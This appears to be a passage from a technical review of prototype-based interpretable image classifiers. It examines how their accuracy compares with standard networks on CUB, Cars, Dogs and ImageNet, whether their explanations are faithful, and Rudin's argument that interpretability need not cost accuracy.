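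In another experiment, participants judged whether the model's prediction was correct. With EPIC, they recognized only 44.7% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29.4% on CUB, compared with 55.3% and 42.7% with InfoDisent. Participants trusted the model's bird predictions too much with both methods, and more so with EPIC.

The ProDG paper reports 73% on ImageNet, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but the tasks appear to differ. ProDG's participants chose between prototypes based on strongly activated classes and prototypes based on random ones, which is probably easier than telling apart the two most likely classes.

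### Accuracy when each region stands alone

Explanations built into a network can also be unfaithful. In a prototype network built on a vision transformer, each feature vector can draw on the whole photograph, so the explanation can point to a bird's head when the evidence came from the wing or the background.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested how much this matters by encoding each explained region without the other patches. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction, since a network that has only processed whole images may fail on isolated regions simply because they are unfamiliar. They trained their own network, IsoPartFormer, entirely under this restriction. The table shows accuracy on CUB in percent.

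| Network | Whole image | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (CaiT-XXS) | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer (CaiT-XXS) | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT (CaiT-XXS) | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| IsoPartFormer (ViT-B) | 92.2 | — | 90.7 |
| IsoPartFormer (ViT-g) | 92.6 | — | 91.9 |

Even after retraining, the three older designs are 29 to 67 points less accurate than with the whole image. ProtoViT's accuracy depends strongly on which regions it uses. With the regions IsoPartFormer finds, it reaches 44.8%, still far below 82.5%.

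IsoPartFormer processes each part separately, allows exchange only between explicit pairs of parts, and shows the user what each pair contributes. Across CUB, Cars and a dataset of aircraft, its accuracy is 0.7 to 3.2 points lower than that of the same model using the whole image. An explanation can therefore tie evidence to the parts it came from with only a small loss of accuracy.

Tomczyk and colleagues also tested whether removing a part from the image had the effect that the explanation implied. The rank correlation between claimed and actual effects was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.17 for ProtoPNet and at most 0.34 for any other network tested. The tests did not include EPIC or Tan and colleagues' method. Both rely on features that may already mix information from different regions, so both may have the same problem.

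### Accurate networks with dissimilar prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues showed why prototypes should not be judged by accuracy. They trained TesNet on a subset of ImageNet with seven classes: big cats, wild cats, domestic cats, foxes, wolves, collies and Swiss mountain dogs. With one prototype per class, it reached about 88% accuracy, but the prototypes had very low similarity to the image regions they matched.

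A prototype network can classify an image correctly without a close match to any prototype, because it only has to rank the correct class first. Suppose a region in a fox photograph is at distance 5.0 from the fox prototype and 5.2 from the wolf prototype. Neither is a close match, but the network correctly predicts a fox. It would make the same prediction if the distances were 0.5 and 5.2. Both predictions count equally toward accuracy, but "this looks like that" is a reasonable explanation only for the second.

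Davoodi and colleagues noticed the seven-prototype result while preparing their main experiments and give no separate human rating for it, but the main experiments support the same conclusion. People found 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes understandable on their own, but judged only 43.0% similar to the regions they matched. For ProtoPNet, the figures were 65.5% and 40.4%. The networks used a small ResNet-18 backbone, and some may have been less accurate than the published versions, so better training might improve these ratings. But people rejected more than half of the matches even for TesNet, which scored highest of the six prototype networks on both measures. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes explain anything.

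## Whether the cost grows as tasks get harder

According to Struski and colleagues, prototype models typically do worse than traditional ones on more complex datasets. They don't define complexity, and the evidence varies with the definition. But if they are right, the small gaps on birds and cars are a poor guide to how much accuracy a user would lose on a harder task.

### Three meanings of "harder"

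A task can be harder because it has more classes, because the images within each class vary more, or because even the standard classifier makes many mistakes. These properties don't always go together. Stanford Dogs has fewer classes than CUB, and detecting pneumonia on a chest X-ray involves only two classes but is hard even for specialists. The claim is that, for a given prototype design and backbone, the accuracy gap grows with at least one of these three properties.

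The cost also has two measures. One is the matched gap in percentage points. The other is the relative increase in errors, which is the matched gap divided by the baseline's error rate:

(baseline accuracy − prototype accuracy) / (100 − baseline accuracy)

Suppose a classifier with a prototype head always makes 10% more errors than the baseline. The accuracy gap is then 0.5 percentage points when the baseline's error rate is 5% and 2 points when it is 20%. The gap in points grows fourfold even though the relative increase in errors stays the same.

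### Evidence that the cost grows

The history of the field fits the claim that the accuracy gap grows as tasks get harder. Researchers published results on bird images for five years before InfoDisent reported the first results on the full ImageNet dataset. But the lack of earlier ImageNet results is weak evidence, because the early designs also took a lot of compute to train and tune at that scale.

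Tan, Zhou and Chen's later test of ProtoPNet is more informative. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet trailed the standard network by 9.6 points on ImageNet, whereas Struski and colleagues list a gap of 1.9 points for the same design and backbone on full CUB images. The standard network's error rate was almost the same on ImageNet (24.9%) and CUB (24.0%), so it can't explain the difference, though the number of classes or the variation within them could.

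The best evidence for the claim comes from ResNet-50, the only backbone with which Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant on all five of their datasets. The table also includes InfoDisent's results with the same backbone. InfoDisent's figures for the fine-grained datasets come from Struski and colleagues, who cropped the CUB and Cars images. A negative number means the prototype network is more accurate.

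| Dataset | Classes | ProtoQuant: baseline errors (%) | Gap (points) | Added errors | InfoDisent: baseline errors (%) | Gap (points) | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 7.2 | −2.6 | −36% | — | — | — |
| Dogs | 120 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 12.6 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Cars | 196 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 7% | 6.9 | 0.2 | 3% |
| CUB | 200 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 13% | 16.8 | 0.2 | 1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 16% | 19.2 | 13.1 | 68% |

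ProtoQuant's accuracy gap grows almost steadily down the table, in both percentage points and relative terms. InfoDisent's gap is small on the fine-grained datasets but much larger on ImageNet. Even if its backbone had the older, less accurate ImageNet weights, InfoDisent would make about a third more errors there than the baseline.

The number of classes and the baseline's error rate rise together in ProtoQuant's results, so five datasets can't show which of them matters. The pattern also depends on the backbone. With DeiT-Small, ProtoQuant falls furthest behind the baseline on Flowers, where the baseline makes the fewest errors. It loses 1.4 points of accuracy there, which increases errors by 39%, but it ties with the baseline on CUB, where the baseline makes the most errors.

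### Relative errors with stronger backbones

On ImageNet, ProtoQuant increases errors by very different percentages on different backbones. The increase is about 16% for ResNet-50, 8% for ConvNeXt-Large and 3% for ViT-B/16, or 5% when compared with the standard ViT-B/16, which uses the class token. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same baseline error rate on the same images, so neither the number of classes nor baseline error can explain the fivefold difference between their increases. InfoDisent's increase varies even more, from 68% with ResNet-50 to less than 1% with MaxViT.

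With the stronger backbones, prototype networks increase errors by a similar percentage on ImageNet and on much smaller datasets. ProtoQuant adds 8% to the errors of ConvNeXt-Large on ImageNet, compared with 7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB and 10% on Dogs. In the results Dubovik and colleagues report, SIDE adds 5% to the errors of SwinV2-S on ImageNet, and between 3% and 5% to those of ResNet-50 on CUB, Cars and Dogs.

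The claim that the accuracy gap grows as tasks get harder holds fairly well for older convolutional backbones, at least from fine-grained datasets to ImageNet. Recent designs on strong backbones show little sign of such growth.

### Why the datasets are hard to compare

Several other things change along with the dataset, including the backbone. Janusz and colleagues used their strongest backbones, ConvNeXt-Large and ViT-B/16, only on ImageNet, and used ConvNeXt-Tiny and DeiT-Small on the smaller datasets. If stronger backbones narrow the accuracy gap and harder tasks widen it, the two effects can cancel out and make the gap look constant.

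ProtoPNet retrains its backbone for bird classification, while ProtoQuant uses a frozen backbone on ImageNet. Because the design, training method and task all differ, comparing the two can't isolate the effect of task difficulty on the accuracy gap.

ImageNet also has more training images per class than CUB, about 1,280 compared with 30. A prototype network could therefore lose the benefit of regularization on ImageNet because there is plenty of data, not because the task is hard.

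On Stanford Dogs, the effect of pretraining can be mistaken for an effect of task difficulty. The dataset's images come from ImageNet, so an ImageNet-pretrained backbone may have trained on some of the test photographs. With ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's accuracy is 8.4 points below the baseline's on Dogs, more than four times its gap on full CUB images. Yet Dogs has fewer classes than CUB and a lower baseline error rate (15.5% versus 24.0%). The gap on Dogs is close to ProtoPNet's 9.6-point gap on ImageNet, and both may come partly from damage to pretrained features rather than from the number of classes.

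A frozen backbone avoids that damage, but the accuracy gap still doesn't follow difficulty. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProtoFM, a prototype head with about 1.3 million trainable parameters on a frozen DINOv2 backbone, and compared it with a linear probe, a linear classifier on the same frozen features. ProtoFM is 3.3 points less accurate than the probe on CUB (86.3% against 89.6%) but 4.2 points more accurate on Cars (92.4% against 88.2%). The two datasets have almost the same number of classes and similar baseline error rates, so either measure of difficulty would predict similar gaps.

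ProtoFM probably leads on Cars because it can adapt DINOv2's features, which the linear probe can't do. It passes each feature vector through a small trained network, the projector, before comparing it with the prototypes. If DINOv2 separates car models less well than bird species, the projector can help more on Cars. A fairer baseline would add a projector of the same size to the linear probe.

Turbé and colleagues also tested ProtoFM on chest X-rays with RAD-DINO, a backbone pretrained on such images. The area under the ROC curve was 86.1% for ProtoFM and 88.4% for the linear probe. This area is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without, so ProtoFM ranked about 20% more pairs wrongly. That relative loss is larger than ProtoQuant's on ImageNet, although this task has two classes instead of 1,000, so a substantial loss evidently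 doesn't require many classes.

Variation within classes has the least evidence of the three, because no experiment here changes it alone. The closest case is Places365, whose scene categories each cover very different-looking places. DisParQ trailed a linear classifier there by only 0.1 points, even though the linear classifier got about 45% of the images wrong. But DisParQ's transformer makes it more flexible than an ordinary prototype network.

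ImageNet would allow a cleaner test of all three meanings of "harder". Researchers could train the same head on the same backbone with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, keeping the number of images per class fixed. To increase variation within a class, they could merge the dog breeds into a single class, "dog", without changing the photographs. The backbone should be pretrained without these images or labels.

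### The gap to the best in figures

The gap between prototype networks and the best standard classifiers also includes differences between backbones. The most accurate prototype network on ImageNet in these comparisons is InfoDisent with MaxViT, at 83.3%. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the backbone of that name, reports 86.3% for a linear probe on the frozen ViT-L/14 version, and more than two points higher with fine-tuning. InfoDisent is therefore 3.0 points less accurate than the frozen version, with 22% more errors, and at least 5 points less accurate than the fine-tuned one, with at least 43% more errors. Other standard classifiers are more accurate still, so the gap to the best of them is larger than these figures.

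A standard MaxViT reaches 83.4%, so the prototype head accounts for only 0.1 points of this 3.0-point gap and the better backbone for the other 2.9. Adding prototypes to the larger DINOv2 backbone could lower accuracy by more than 0.1 points, because the loss varies so much between backbones.

On CUB, the most accurate single prototype network is ST-ProtoPNet, which reaches 88.0% on full images with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. Three unconstrained or less constrained results put this in perspective:

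| Classifier | CUB accuracy (%) | Lead over ST-ProtoPNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear probe on DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 89.6 | 1.6 |
| IsoPartFormer (ViT-g), using the whole image | 92.6 | 4.6 |

The last model shows that accuracy can be much higher when the evidence for each part can come from the whole photograph, though it is not a standard classifier. ST-ProtoPNet makes 15% more errors than the linear probe and 62% more than IsoPartFormer.

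Prototype networks trail a DINOv2 linear probe by somewhat more on ImageNet (3.0 percentage points) than on CUB (1.6). Against the strongest results for each dataset, the two gaps are about the same size. Neither comparison isolates the effect of task difficulty, because the best classifiers use larger backbones and far more pretraining data than the prototype networks.

### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

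Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's designers, rejects the idea that harder problems require uninterpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The word "necessarily" matters because one interpretable model that matched the best black box on a task would refute a necessary trade-off on that task.

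Much of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. On such data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Interpretability can therefore increase accuracy over several rounds of work, which a comparison on a fixed benchmark can't measure.

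Individual pixels have no such meaning, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Her main example in that field is ProtoPNet, which she describes as approximately as accurate as the network it was built from. That is a fair description of the average gap on cropped bird images, but it fits the losses with newer backbones, on dogs, or on ImageNet less well. More recent designs support her argument better than ProtoPNet does.

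Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. For any dataset, one can define the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. The argument has three steps:

1. A finite dataset can't single out one model, so many different models fit it almost equally well.
2. If these models are numerous and varied, some of them can probably be approximated by simpler functions.
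3. The Rashomon set then probably contains a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

Rudin presents this as a theory, not a proof, and notes that such a model may be hard to find. The argument's first step also weakens as the dataset grows, because more examples rule out more models, so the argument is more convincing for CUB than for ImageNet. Still, if the margin is one percentage point from the baseline on the same backbone, several prototype networks are within it even on ImageNet, including SIDE with SwinV2-S and ProtoQuant with ViT-B/16.

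### Sets of nearly equal prototype networks

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into Proto-RSet, a tool that lets users edit a ProtoPNet without retraining it. Finding every good ProtoPNet is infeasible, so they fixed the backbone and prototypes and varied only the last layer. They also let each prototype count only toward its own class, which leaves one weight per prototype.

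The training loss L is now a convex function of the weight vector w and has a single lowest value, at w\*. Near that point, a quadratic function approximates it well:

L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If θ is the highest loss the user will accept, the acceptable weights are those that satisfy

(w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w\*))

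This region is an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. Suppose a network had only one weight, with a best value of 1.2, a curvature of 0.5 and an allowed increase in loss of 0.04. The weight could then lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.6. That range excludes zero, so the network would need this prototype.

With many weights, one prototype can often replace another. To remove a prototype, Proto-RSet looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the ellipsoid contains no such point, the tool warns the user that the prototype can't be removed within the allowed loss.

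Restricting each prototype to its own class also makes the calculation practical. For a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, it shrinks H from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (The paper gives 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, which are the correct amounts in bits, not bytes.)

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on CUB, Cars and Dogs, with six backbones for each dataset. They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in all 18 cases. In a second experiment, they added colored squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species so that the network learned to rely on the squares. Thirty-one participants then removed the prototypes that showed squares, about 81 each on average. Validation accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on average.

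Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of the 21 prototypes in a network for classifying skin lesions either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them changed accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When the researchers removed the tenth despite a warning from Proto-RSet, accuracy fell to 57.9%, which shows that the network depended on a prototype that made little sense as an explanation.

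These experiments support the first step of Rudin's argument, since many different prototype networks fit the same data about equally well. *This Looks Better than That* similarly reports many equally accurate models whose prototype scores differ widely. A user can therefore often get better explanations at the same accuracy.

Proto-RSet measures the allowed loss relative to the best weights for a given backbone and set of prototypes, so it doesn't test whether prototype networks can match standard ones. If the network with those weights trails a standard classifier by five points, the other networks within the allowed loss will probably trail by about as much.

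### What a restricted class of models can and cannot fit

The main theoretical objection to Rudin is that requiring interpretability can only reduce the choice of models. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, make this precise by treating interpretable models as a subset of a larger class. No model in the subset can fit the training data better than the best-fitting model in the whole class, because the class includes the subset.

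This doesn't settle which model will be more accurate on new images. Dziugaite and colleagues divide a trained model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve on new data. The estimation error is the additional error that arises because training on limited data produced a different model. A constraint can't reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error. This regularization effect may help OPAL on small datasets.

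More training data can shift the advantage from a prototype network to a standard one. In an invented example, the standard network has an approximation error of 10% and the prototype network has one of 12%. On a small dataset, their estimation errors are 8 and 4 points, so the prototype network is ahead, with a total error of 16% against 18%. Both networks then get 43 times as many training images, roughly the ratio of images per class between ImageNet and CUB. If the estimation errors shrink by the square root of that factor, as in a standard bound, they fall to about 1.2 and 0.6 points. The standard network is then ahead, with a total error of 11.2% against 12.6%.

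The task and the two classes of models are the same in both cases, so the accuracy gap has grown without the task getting any harder. OPAL's results fit this pattern, since it leads by several points on CUB but trails by 0.6 on ImageNet. On this account, a prototype network could even outperform a standard classifier on a hard task with few training images.

The theory fits prototype networks only loosely. It applies to InfoDisent's non-negative weights, for example, because a version with unrestricted weights could reproduce any version with non-negative weights. But a standard head can't reproduce a prototype head exactly, because it averages features and adds them up, whereas a prototype head takes a maximum. With a frozen backbone, neither set of models contains the other, so the prototype network may fit even the training data better. Dziugaite and colleagues also assume that the set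 of interpretable models doesn't depend on the training data, but projection requires each prototype to be a patch from a training image.

Even when a good interpretable model exists, it may take too long to find. One example is a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. No efficient method can learn such rules in general, unless a widely held conjecture is false. The problem becomes manageable if the learner may use a much longer rule built from combinations of three conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 such combinations, so the longer rule can be much harder to read.

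Prototype networks are harder to train than standard classifiers, so some of ProtoPNet's 9.6-point accuracy loss on ImageNet may reflect poor training settings rather than a limit on what its prototypes can express.
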